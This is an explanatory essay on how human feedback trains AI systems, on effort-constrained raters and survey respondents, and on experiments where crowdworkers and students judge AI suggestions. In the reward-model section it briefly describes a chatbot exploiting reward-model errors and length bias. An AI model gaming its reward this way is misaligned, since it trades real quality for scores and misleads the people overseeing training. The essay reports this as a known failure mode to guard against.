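# Effort-constrained users and the reliability of the feedback they give AI systems

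## How AI systems learn from people, and why an answer costs something

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on feedback, meaning any human response used to train or adjust the system. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and then to imitate good answers that people wrote for it. Developers then train it toward the kinds of answers that people prefer, a step usually called RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this sequence as the typical way to train modern language models.

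The feedback comes from two groups. Companies pay or recruit raters to judge outputs. Users want the outputs for their own purposes, and whatever they reveal about quality is a by-product. A considered response takes time and thought, and both groups have reasons to put in less. Survey researchers, who encountered this problem long before chatbots existed, use the term "respondent burden" for the time, thought and annoyance that a question imposes on the person answering it. This burden matters for AI because the training data usually contain the response but not how much care went into it, so a click after five minutes of checking looks the same as a click after three seconds.

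### What each kind of feedback asks of a person

Developers using RLHF most often ask raters for comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, checks the claims that seem to matter, and marks the better answer. Developers like comparisons because people usually find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers can also ask for a rating of a single answer, either on a scale or as a thumbs up or down. This roughly halves the reading, but the rater has to decide what deserves a four out of five.

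Whether a comparison is also quicker than a rating depends on how much the person has to take in first. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small survey, people took 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to score them directly. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing image captions had no significant speed advantage over rating them. A judgment took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the captions. With long answers, almost all the time goes on reading. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to compare two long responses to a deliberately hard query. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose only 9 percent, to 455 seconds. A hurried rater can therefore save time mainly by reading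 less.

Explaining a judgment can take far longer than making it. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items in each of two datasets. A judgment alone took them a little under a minute on average, and explaining it aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that preferences and other simple judgments dominate feedback for language models, and the extra time needed to give reasons may help explain why.

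Editing an output takes more kinds of work than giving a verdict on it. The user has to read the output, find the fault, know what should replace it, and type the replacement. The developer then learns where the output went wrong as well as that it did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines corrective feedback as a change to existing behaviour that makes it better than it was, so every edit also yields a comparison in which the new text is preferred to the old. The definition requires only improvement, so a user who fixes one error and leaves two has still met it.

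Clicks, scrolling and copied passages take no extra effort from users. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam gaze of crowd workers as they asked chatbots questions. A model with access to those traces predicted the workers' preferences with 64 percent accuracy, against 55 percent for a model that had only the text. The recordings also show that some workers read steadily to the end, others went back over what they had already seen, and some barely read the response. Webcam tracking is rough, so the group that barely read may be smaller than it appears. But all the workers had to score or compare the answers before they could ask their next question, so even those who barely read the response supplied labels.

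Accepting an answer without changing it takes no effort, and most users offer little other feedback. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of only 1 to 3 percent who give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer can take a user's silence for agreement, and it may be, but the user may also have missed a mistake, or noticed it and given up, often politely. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users as they use it, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. The few users who give optional ratings tend to do so when an answer is very good or very bad, so their ratings are a poor sample of the ordinary answers in between.

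Developers could ask users for feedback more often, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that direct requests can disrupt the conversation. They tried instead to extract feedback from users' next messages. Training on the content of those messages improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Developers pay raters to compare answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the human labour at $1.30 to $1.55 a pair, against one to two cents when AI models both write the answers and choose between them. Differences in wages and tasks probably explain the spread in the human figures. Even at the lowest figure, developers have a reason to ask people for less feedback.

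### From comparisons to a reward model

Each comparison record contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Raters cannot judge every new answer a chatbot produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in their place. The reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a given prompt and answer. A higher number should mean that people would like the answer more.

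To get from choices to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It sets the log odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal to the difference between their rewards, or equivalently:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the better answer 73 percent of the time. Training works in reverse, adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Where raters split 73 to 27, the fitted gap is close to 1, and where they split evenly, it is close to zero. The predicted choices depend only on the gaps between rewards. Adding ten to every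 reward would not change them, so a reward has no meaning as an absolute grade.

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the version that learned by imitation. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a chatbot trained hard to score well can drift into answers that exploit the reward model's errors and are no better for people. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, but they assume the same link between reward and choice.

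A trained system's learned objective, the goal it actually comes to pursue, may differ from what the people giving feedback wanted. This can happen because the system exploits errors in the reward model, or because of flaws in the labels themselves. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lists fluency, length, format and confidence as features that evaluators can check with little effort, while they may miss properties that take deliberation to see. Suppose raters favour the longer answer whenever checking both would take ten minutes. Training then rewards length and makes the answers longer, although no rater wanted length for its own sake.

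### Satisficing

Economists and psychologists have long asked how much care people will take. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, rejected economists' assumption that people survey every option, attach a value to each outcome and pick the best, because he saw no evidence that they do this in complex choices. In one of his examples, a homeowner who is selling settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The acceptable level, which psychologists call the aspiration level, rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are not. A year later Simon named this strategy satisficing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce his basic model to a loop in which people set an aspiration level, search until something meets it, and, if nothing does within a fixed time, lower the level and search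 again.

A user who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in much the same position as the owner of the house. Drafts arrive one at a time, and the user keeps the first that is good enough. After three poor drafts, the user may accept a fourth that they would have rejected at the start. The log records the acceptance but not how far the user's standard had dropped.

Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, applied the idea to survey questions. In his account, a careful answer takes four steps. The respondent has to understand the question (comprehension), search memory for relevant information (retrieval), combine that information into an opinion (judgment), and match the opinion to one of the answers offered (response selection). A rater comparing two chatbot answers to a medical question has to understand both answers as well as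 the question, and retrieval may mean looking up a drug dose.

Satisficing can be weak or strong. In the weak form, a person goes through all the steps of answering, but carelessly. The rater skims, relies on the first relevant fact they recall, and favors whichever response sounds confident. In the strong form, a person skips retrieval and judgment and picks an answer that looks defensible, such as the left-hand response or "about the same", without having read either response. Careless judgments still carry some information about quality, though distorted toward whatever is easy to notice, while answers given without judgment carry none and may depend heavily on the page layout.

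Krosnick names three conditions that affect the likelihood of satisficing: the difficulty of the task, the person's ability to do it, and their motivation to do it well. The same question can therefore get a careful answer from one rater and a careless one from another. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose at a glance, while a layperson would need a reference book, a quarter of an hour, and enough motivation to look it up. Task difficulty is a particular problem for AI feedback because it tends to rise as systems take on longer and more expert work, while raters' ability and motivation may stay the same.

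### Rational inattention

Simon's seller never calculates what further searching would be worth. Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced around the turn of the century, treats people as if they did. A person facing a choice can find out as much or as little as they like about the options, and information has a price. In the notation that Xing uses, the person chooses how to decide so as to maximise

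expected payoff − κ × I(facts; choice)

Here κ (kappa) is the cost of a unit of information, and I is the mutual information between the facts and the choice, which measures how closely the choice tracks the facts. It is zero when a person chooses without looking, and it rises as the choice depends more reliably on which option is actually better. This measure of effort has a simple interpretation. If people learn by asking yes-or-no questions that each take the same effort, their total effort is proportional to the number of questions they expect to ask.

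Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what such a person does. If option i has true payoff v(i), the person picks it with probability

P(i) = p(i) exp(v(i)/κ) / Σ p(j) exp(v(j)/κ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The term p(i) is the person's default tendency, the probability of choosing option i before looking at the particular case. It depends on prior beliefs and on the cost of information. An option that usually turns out well gets a head start, and the dearer the information, the more that head start counts. When nothing distinguishes the options in advance, the default tendencies are equal and cancel out. For two options what remains is the Bradley-Terry formula with the payoff gap divided by κ.

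If a user has two drafts, one worth 2 and the other worth 0, and doesn't know beforehand which is which, they pick the better one 88 percent of the time at κ = 1. If dense text or tiredness raises κ to 4, the figure falls to 62 percent, even though the difference in quality is the same.

Both users are doing the best they can. A guess would bring in 1 on average and take no effort. With κ at 1, the 88 percent strategy brings in 1.76, minus 0.33 for effort, which leaves 1.43. Certainty would bring in 2, minus 0.69 for effort, which leaves only 1.31, so checking until certain would be a mistake. With κ at 4, the effort needed for certainty would be 2.77, more than the better draft is worth. A brief look is the best choice and leaves 1.12, barely more than a guess. A reward model that took the second user's choices at face value would record a gap of 0.5 between the drafts, when the true gap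 is 2. Xing calls the factor that shrinks the gap, here one quarter, the attention multiplier.

### A stopping rule or an optimum

The theories differ over how a person comes to stop. Satisficing is a stopping rule that a person can follow without knowing how much effort further search would take or what it would yield. Rational inattention describes the optimum given the effort required. Simon objected to models of the second kind before rational inattention was proposed, because people do not generally know how much effort is required. In an appendix, he derived the best possible acceptance price for the house and observed that computing it would require virtually complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. The usual reply is Milton Friedman's argument that a theory should be judged by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions.

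Some of the predictions differ. A satisficer takes the first acceptable option, so the order of the drafts can affect which one they choose. In the formula above, order has no effect unless it enters through the default tendency. For a rationally inattentive person, multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect on choices as cutting κ to a quarter, so the tired user with κ at 4 would be back at 88 percent. A satisficer takes more care only if higher stakes raise their aspiration level.

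Artinger and colleagues report an experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin that supports the idea that people search with a stopping rule. Participants who had to work out the value of each option moved to better ones as they searched, and stopped once they found one above their aspiration level. This behaviour is also consistent with optimising, because when a searcher knows the distribution of the options' values, the best strategy is often to stop at a threshold.

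For feedback, what the two theories share matters more than how they differ. Under both, people stop roughly when the effort of continuing would outweigh the benefit to themselves, whether they calculate that point or find it by feel.

### Who gains from an answer

Much of the gain from feedback goes to the developer and later users, because the user who explains what was wrong with an answer has already received it. If an explanation takes two minutes to write and saves ten thousand later users one second each, those users save almost three hours in total.

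Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *The Market for Evaluations*, analysed this problem when online reviews were new. An evaluation is close to a public good, because one person can use it without leaving any less for the next. When people supply public goods voluntarily, they supply too few because they don't count the benefit to others. Each person also does better to wait and let someone else try the product first. Avery and colleagues propose a market in which those who choose later compensate those who evaluated early. Besides an efficient supply of evaluations, they wanted a scheme that balances its budget, charges everyone the same price for the same action, and keeps participation voluntary. They could guarantee any two of those three properties, but not all three.

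The same reasoning applies to how carefully people give feedback, as well as how much they give. Suppose that picking the better of two answers is worth 2 to everyone together but only 0.5 to the person picking. At κ = 1, that person picks correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for someone who counted the full benefit. Users have more reason to be careful with edits because they need the corrected text, but only as careful as their own purpose requires. Payment gives raters a private reason to submit an answer, but it gives them a reason to think about that answer only if the pay depends in some way on the quality of their judgment.

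Avery and colleagues assume in their model that people report honestly, and they do not treat effort as a choice. They noted that rewarding evaluators who agree with one another could induce effort, but might also encourage collusion and discourage unusual opinions. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) later designed a scoring system that pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. If the other raters are honest, each rater does best by reporting honestly, and the organiser can raise the payments enough to make the effort worthwhile.

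## What surveys show about answers that take effort

Survey researchers can study how people save effort when answering questions by randomly varying the wording, order or length of a questionnaire, and sometimes by checking the answers against official records. Krosnick's account of satisficing predicts particular shortcuts, most of which leave traces that researchers can count.

### Shortcuts in ordinary questions

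Some people take the first acceptable option when they answer a survey. In 1987 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested this with a question from the General Social Survey, a large US survey, that asked people to choose the three most important qualities in a child from a printed list of thirteen. Some respondents got the list in reverse order. People chose a quality more often when it was near the top, especially if they had little schooling or a small vocabulary. In 2008 Mirta Galesic and colleagues tracked respondents' eyes and found that they spent more time looking at the first few options than at the last. A rater who reads the left-hand AI answer carefully and skims the right-hand one is doing much the same.

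People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In an experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described in 1981, about 60 percent of a random half of the respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57 percent of the other half agreed with the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame. Because the halves were random, at least roughly one person in six would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. They may agree because it takes less thought than looking for an objection, but politeness could produce the same result.

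Giving every item the same rating is easy to detect. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, looked for this shortcut in two student surveys, along with skipped questions, early exits and rushing. They counted identical ratings only when a student gave the same rating to every item in a block of at least five. In the larger survey, of 20,952 students in Lithuania, 61 percent took at least one of the four shortcuts and 13 percent took two or more. The 61 percent figure overstates the problem, because a single skipped question was enough to count, and 39 percent of the students had skipped one. Rushing meant going faster than the most common pace, so the measure also included students who simply read quickly.

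"Don't know" is harder to interpret, because the person may really have no opinion. Survey designers often offer a no-opinion option so that people without a view need not invent one. Krosnick and colleagues questioned this practice in 2002, using nine experiments in three household surveys. The people most drawn to the option had the least education or put little effort into answering. People also chose it more often late in the interview, and when they answered in secret rather than aloud. Answers were no less consistent over time when the option was left out. If it had mainly drawn people with no opinion, removing it should have produced more arbitrary answers and made the data less consistent. So at least some of the people who say "don't know" have a view and are avoiding the work of forming an answer.

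### Long questionnaires

In a 2009 study, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and shuffled the order of the questions. The longer the announced time, the fewer people started and the fewer finished. On the later questions, those who carried on answered faster, wrote less and gave more uniform ratings. Getting used to the questionnaire might explain the speed, but it is a poor explanation for the shorter written answers.

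In a 2023 study, Dahyeon Jeong and colleagues measured fatigue in two- to three-hour household interviews by randomising the order of the questions. An extra hour of interviewing made respondents 10 to 64 percent more likely to skip a question. It also lowered recorded spending on food by 25 percent, because respondents left out purchases.

### How respondents learn to answer "no"

The food figures were wrong in only one direction, and the clearest evidence on such errors comes from filter questions, which determine whether a respondent has to answer further questions. For example, a survey might ask whether anyone in the household has bought shoes in the past three months. After a "yes", the interviewer asks what the shoes cost, which month the household bought them in, and who they were for. After a "no", the interviewer moves on to coats.

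Surveys can arrange filter questions and their follow-ups in two ways. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each "yes", so respondents soon learn that another "yes" will bring more questions. In the grouped format, respondents answer all the filter questions in a section before they see any follow-ups, so they can't learn this while answering the filters. If people say "no" to save time, the interleafed format should collect fewer "yes" answers.

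It usually does. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) compared the formats in four data sets from three countries. *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey* (Eckman, 2021) added a fifth comparison. All five comparisons assigned respondents to a format at random.

| Survey | Mode | "Yes", interleafed | "Yes", grouped | Gap in points |
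|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel, April 2012 | Web | 36.6% | 42.9% | 6.3 |
| Dutch panel, May 2012 | Web | 35.6% | 43.3% | 7.7 |
| German survey, 2011 | Telephone | 37.9% | 42.4% | 4.5 |
| US leisure survey, 2013 | Face to face | 46.2% | 49.5% | 3.3 |
| US purchases survey, 2019 | Web | 36.8% | 42.9% | 6.1 |

The row labels in Bach and colleagues' table are the other way round, but the interleafed figure is lower in both their text and their regressions. The gap in the face-to-face survey, which had only 304 respondents, could be due to chance. It may also be smaller because people are more honest with an interviewer in the room.

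A gap between formats could mean that people in the interleafed format leave things out, or that people in the grouped format, who hear one yes-or-no question after another, fall into agreeing and give false "yes" answers. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tried to separate these explanations with the German telephone survey. They had drawn their sample from administrative labour market records, so they could check answers against them. The records strongly supported the first explanation and gave less support to the second. Survey researchers call such omissions motivated misreporting.

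The evidence on accuracy is mixed. An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers also found a gap, which widened as people answered more filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder. Both results are what one would expect if people learn that answering "yes" means more work. But where those researchers could check the answers, the grouped format was no more accurate. Eckman and colleagues also found that the underreporting does not always occur.

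The problem extends to official statistics. The US Consumer Expenditure Interview Survey asks hundreds of interleafed questions about purchases, and the results help set the weights in the Consumer Price Index, the official measure of inflation. The first interview takes a median of 75 minutes. When asked, half of the field staff said that respondents frequently or very frequently learn that answering "yes" makes the interview longer.

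Eckman could not experiment on the official survey, so she built a web survey that copied three of its sections and gave it to 2,198 members of an online panel. She then used the web results to predict how 932 respondents to the official survey would have answered in the grouped format. They had said "yes" to 33.8 percent of the filter questions, and the combined estimate from twelve statistical models was 38.7 percent for the grouped format. The missing purchases were concentrated in clothing, where the gap was about ten points. There was no clear gap for utilities, which usually come before the other two sections. The overall gap of about five points is uncertain, with a standard error of about two points. The estimate also assumes that the models adjust for every relevant difference between the two groups, which were quite different. Half of the web panel was under 35, compared with an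 eighth of the official sample.

In the web survey, which presented the sections in random order, people gave about 4 percent fewer "yes" answers in the second section and 5.5 percent fewer in the third than in the first. By the second section, even people in the grouped format have learned that a "yes" leads to follow-up questions. The grouped figures are therefore probably too low as well, which would make true underreporting larger than the gap between the formats.

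Interviewers, like respondents, can learn that a "no" to a filter question shortens their work. Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman (2015), in *Do interviewers manipulate responses to filter questions?*, compared telephone and face-to-face interviewers. The telephone interviewers, who were paid by the hour and monitored more closely, collected more "yes" answers as they gained experience. The face-to-face interviewers, who were paid per interview and monitored less, collected fewer. Because pay, monitoring and mode all differed, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. It suggests that experience can make people better at a task or better at avoiding it, depending on how they are paid and supervised.

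### Why the error does not average out

Suppose that a share p of people ought to answer "yes", and that a fraction m of them say "no" to avoid the follow-ups. Almost nobody has a reason to do the opposite, because a false "yes" only brings more questions. The expected share of recorded "yes" answers is then

p × (1 − m)

If the grouped figure in Eckman's web survey is correct, the true purchase rate p is 42.9 percent. The interleafed format recorded 36.8 percent, so the share of purchases that go unreported, m, is about 14 percent, or roughly one in seven. Surveying a hundred times as many people would cut the random error to a tenth, but the result would still settle at 36.8 percent, and the researcher would be more confident in a wrong number.

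Random carelessness does less harm than avoiding work, which can reverse a result. If some raters choose between two chatbot answers by tossing a coin, they pull the split towards 50–50, but the better answer stays ahead, and adding more raters makes its lead clearer. By contrast, if 55 percent of people should say "yes" and 14 percent of those say "no" to avoid work, the survey records only 47 percent "yes".

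Forgetting and embarrassment also produce false "no" answers. When researchers compare US household surveys with government records of benefit payments, they find many recipients who fail to report a benefit and few people who report one they never had. Motivated misreporting differs in that it depends on the order of the questions, whereas people should forget as many pairs of shoes in one format as in the other.

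Grouping the filter questions may produce more honest "yes" answers, but it may also make the follow-up answers worse. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, which used sections of the expenditure survey, found signs that grouping makes the task mentally harder, since people have to leave each item and come back to it later. A designer who groups the questions may therefore lose some of the detail that the filter questions were there to collect.

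### How well the theory holds up

Satisficing is a popular explanation among survey researchers, partly because it fits so many bad answers. Caroline Roberts and colleagues found 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015 that used the idea to judge the quality of survey data. Their 2019 review suggests that the theory may hold better for some kinds of response error than for others. Krosnick's account includes difficulty, ability and motivation, so a researcher can usually find one of the three to explain a bad answer after the fact. Predicting who will take a shortcut and when is a better test of the theory, and some of those predictions have failed.

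Bach and colleagues found that the gap between the formats was not significantly larger among reluctant respondents in any of the four datasets, even though people who nearly refused to take part should be the most eager to finish the interview. They estimated how likely each person had been to respond, in some cases using 116 or more facts about them, and compared the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. The result is firmer for the Dutch and German data than for the small face-to-face survey. People's general willingness to take part may matter less than what they expect to happen if they answer "yes" to the next question.

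The two Dutch rows in the table come from the same panel, surveyed a month apart. Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, found no support for the idea that people would say "no" more often in the second questionnaire because they remembered the first.

Eggs and Jäckle, in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied a task unusually similar to accepting an AI's suggestion. Some panel surveys remind people of their previous answer and ask whether it still holds. In this survey, some of the reminders were false, and the researchers had records of the benefits respondents had actually received. People with a more complicated history were more likely to confirm a false reminder. Measures of ability and motivation did not predict who would confirm one, and neither did the shortcuts people took elsewhere in the survey. Of Krosnick's three conditions,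 only difficulty clearly mattered, so the results support only part of the theory. They also mean that a developer could not have found the unreliable answers by screening out people who looked careless.

The most surprising results come from work much like AI data labelling. *Data Quality Concerns in Scientific Tasks*, by Hsieh, Eckman and colleagues, compared members of an online panel with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In preliminary results from the participants who answered a lifestyle survey, only the Mechanical Turk workers said "yes" less often in the interleafed format. But a poster from the same project, *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, by Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues, reports that format had no significant effect in the survey.

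Other participants looked at 40 photographs of buildings in Haiti after the earthquake. They marked whether they could see a beam, a column, a slab or a wall, and each "yes" led to questions about damage. Here the effect was reversed. People reported an average of 87.1 visible elements when the follow-ups came immediately, and 68.7 when the questions were grouped. Perhaps they thought a "yes" looked more diligent. Mechanical Turk workers, whose clients' approval rates are recorded, did say "yes" more often than the panel members. But many people also have trouble telling a beam from a slab, and the project had not yet analysed which labels were correct, so lack of skill explains these answers about as well as effort does.

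The older findings are open to the same doubt. People with less education may choose "don't know" more often because they know less about the subject. Someone who gives five items the same rating may see no difference between them, or may not understand the question. If a form asks whether a chatbot's answer was "good", and the answer was accurate but rude, a careful rater might well choose the middle of the scale. These responses would look the same as ones given with little effort, but the remedies are different. Higher pay or a shorter form may help with low effort, while lack of skill requires a different rater and a vague question needs rewriting.

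### Predictions for AI feedback

If people treat requests for feedback on AI as they treat questionnaires, the survey findings lead to six predictions.

- When marking an AI's answer as wrong brings extra work, people will mark fewer answers as wrong. This follows from the filter questions, and the Haiti photographs suggest that it could fail where people believe that extra work will earn them approval.
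- Collecting more feedback will not remove that error, because almost everyone who misreports does so in the same direction.
- People will accept more of an AI's mistakes when the correct answer is hard to work out, even if they are able and willing, as they did with the false reminders.
- Late in a long session, raters will answer faster, explain less, skip more and give more uniform ratings, as respondents do near the end of long questionnaires.
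- When two answers are long, raters will favour the one they see first, as respondents favour options near the top of a list.
- Raters who are paid per item and seldom checked will get better at avoiding work as they gain experience, as the face-to-face interviewers seem to have done.

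## An experiment in which correcting the AI meant extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the prediction about extra work on 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States.

Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker marked as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions along its value chain.) Experts had already worked out the right figures, so the researchers could score every answer. Although the statements were attributed to an AI, the researchers wrote them by hand and modeled the errors on the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

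The experiment randomised three things. Half the workers had to type the correct figure whenever they marked an AI suggestion as incorrect, while the other half only had to click. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the workers read, just before they started, that the most accurate 10 percent would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee.

The researchers scored only the last seven suggestions, four of which were wrong and three right. A worker who accepted everything would have scored 43 percent, and one who rejected everything 57 percent. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that a worker accepted, and overcorrection is the share of right ones that a worker rejected.

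### Fewer corrections without more mistakes

Workers who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as the survey research predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent (p = 0.028). In a regression that adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy did not differ between the groups, but these workers still made fewer corrections and rejected fewer right suggestions.

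The paper's abstract is gloomier, stating that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". Both claims are defensible, but someone who read only the abstract would expect accuracy to have fallen. "Engagement" here means the number of corrections, which also falls when workers leave right figures alone. The requirement changed the kind of errors workers made more than the number of errors. If undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points, overcorrection must have fallen by almost 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2 points on these seven suggestions.

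Workers' wish to avoid typing would explain both changes. But having to enter a replacement figure may also have led workers to check their suspicions. A worker who doubted a correct figure would have to look for a better one, might not find it, and would then accept the original. This would reduce overcorrection even if workers didn't mind the typing. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the workers who had to type a figure also had to find it.

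Tennis officials shifted their errors in a similar way. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed where the ball had landed. If it overturned an "in" call during a rally, that settled the point. If it overturned an "out" call, play had already stopped, and the umpire had to make a disputable ruling on whether to award the point or replay it. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, looked at balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line. With challenges in place, the share of "out" balls wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the share of "in" balls wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Within 100 millimetres of the line, officials made no more errors overall than before. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment,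 but it comes from professionals doing their real job.

Undercorrection feeds the AI's mistake back to it as an approved label, while overcorrection discards a correct label and, where the worker has to type a replacement, may introduce a wrong number. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time, a shift towards accepting its suggestions will probably make the labels more accurate overall. But reviewers would then be more likely to miss the other 5 percent, which are the cases the AI can learn most from.

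Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections. The judges would then have no typing to avoid. The second group could also catch needless rejections, if the form lets them mark the original figure as correct.

### Some errors were much easier to see

Workers caught 82 percent of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77 percent of the errors in which the AI had supposedly taken a number from the wrong cell, and so from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but workers had to apply them to the table, whereas they could find a wrong digit by simply comparing numbers.

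Workers also struggled to recognise that a figure from BlackBerry's report was correct. They had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, and only 21 percent judged the figure correctly. It seems to have been one of the three correct suggestions that counted towards the score. If so, it added about 26 percentage points to the average overcorrection rate, which then reflects the difficulty of one table as much as how people treat AI.

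Developers often collect several labels per item and use the majority answer. This would work well for the wrong digits but make things worse for the rule-based errors, because 69 percent of workers accepted those errors and a majority vote would usually approve them. A system trained on the result could learn to copy numbers accurately but still misapply the rules.

### The bonus, first impressions and attitudes to AI

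The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. It may have been too small. A worker with an average chance of reaching the top 10 percent would earn 7.5 pence from it on average, about 4 percent of the basic fee. Or the workers may already have been doing their best, in which case more money could not have made up for gaps in their knowledge of the accounting rules.

First impressions made no difference either. Workers who had just seen three wrong suggestions judged the next seven much as the others did. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. It is also possible that some workers didn't notice the wrong suggestions, which then couldn't have lowered their opinion of the AI.

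Workers' accuracy did vary with their attitudes to AI. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half corrected more suggestions. They missed fewer errors and rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. This link held after adjustment for demographics and time spent. But the researchers could not randomise attitudes, and the test favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the AI were usually right, the sceptics' needless rejections would lower their accuracy more, and their advantage could disappear.

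### What rational inattention explains

Rational inattention predicts the main result quite well. Suppose that a correct verdict is worth b to the worker and that typing a replacement costs c in effort. With κ as the cost of information, Matějka and McKay's formula gives the log odds of rejecting a figure:

- if the figure is wrong: d + (b − c)/κ
- if the figure is right: d − (b + c)/κ

Here d is the worker's leaning towards rejection before looking at the table. The effort of typing lowers both log odds by c/κ, and lowers them further by reducing d, so undercorrection rises and overcorrection falls. The distance between the two log odds, 2b/κ, measures how well the worker tells wrong figures from right ones, and it does not include the effort of typing.

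If typing lowers both log odds by 0.5, a worker who rejects 73 percent of wrong figures and 27 percent of right ones would instead reject 62 percent and 18 percent. On four wrong and three right suggestions, the worker's accuracy would fall only from 73 to 71 percent, even though undercorrection would rise by 11 points. The experiment found a small rise in accuracy, or no change after adjustment, so the formula predicts the direction of the errors correctly but slightly underestimates the benefit. The search for a replacement figure may explain the difference.

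Attitudes also fit if a favourable view of AI lowers d. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much to check. Advice can make the person confident enough to stop checking. They prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as right and wrong, advice never makes the final decisions worse on average. With three or more possibilities, advice can make them worse, because the person may stop when further checking would still have improved the decision. The proof assumes that people know how reliable the advice is, but the crowdworkers did not. Every worker in the emissions experiment saw suggestions, so it is impossible to tell whether the suggestions helped.

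Other results fit the theory less well. Three wrong suggestions in a row should make a rational worker more suspicious, but they did not. A bonus should raise b and improve discrimination, though this bonus was too small to test that well. Slower workers missed fewer errors, as the theory suggests, but they also rejected more correct figures. If they were simply gathering more information, they should have made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

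### When both answers take work

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, found that students' choices changed when accepting and rejecting required the same extra effort. Under the formula, choices should stay the same because equal effort added to both options cancels out. Students on a university data science course each wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, a language model. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four contained planted flaws: a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a reason for every decision.

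Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, while the other students accepted 65 percent. They also accepted 86 percent of the sound suggestions, compared with 81 percent for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. So writing reasons helped students tell good suggestions from bad, whereas the typing requirement in the emissions experiment mainly made people more likely to accept suggestions.

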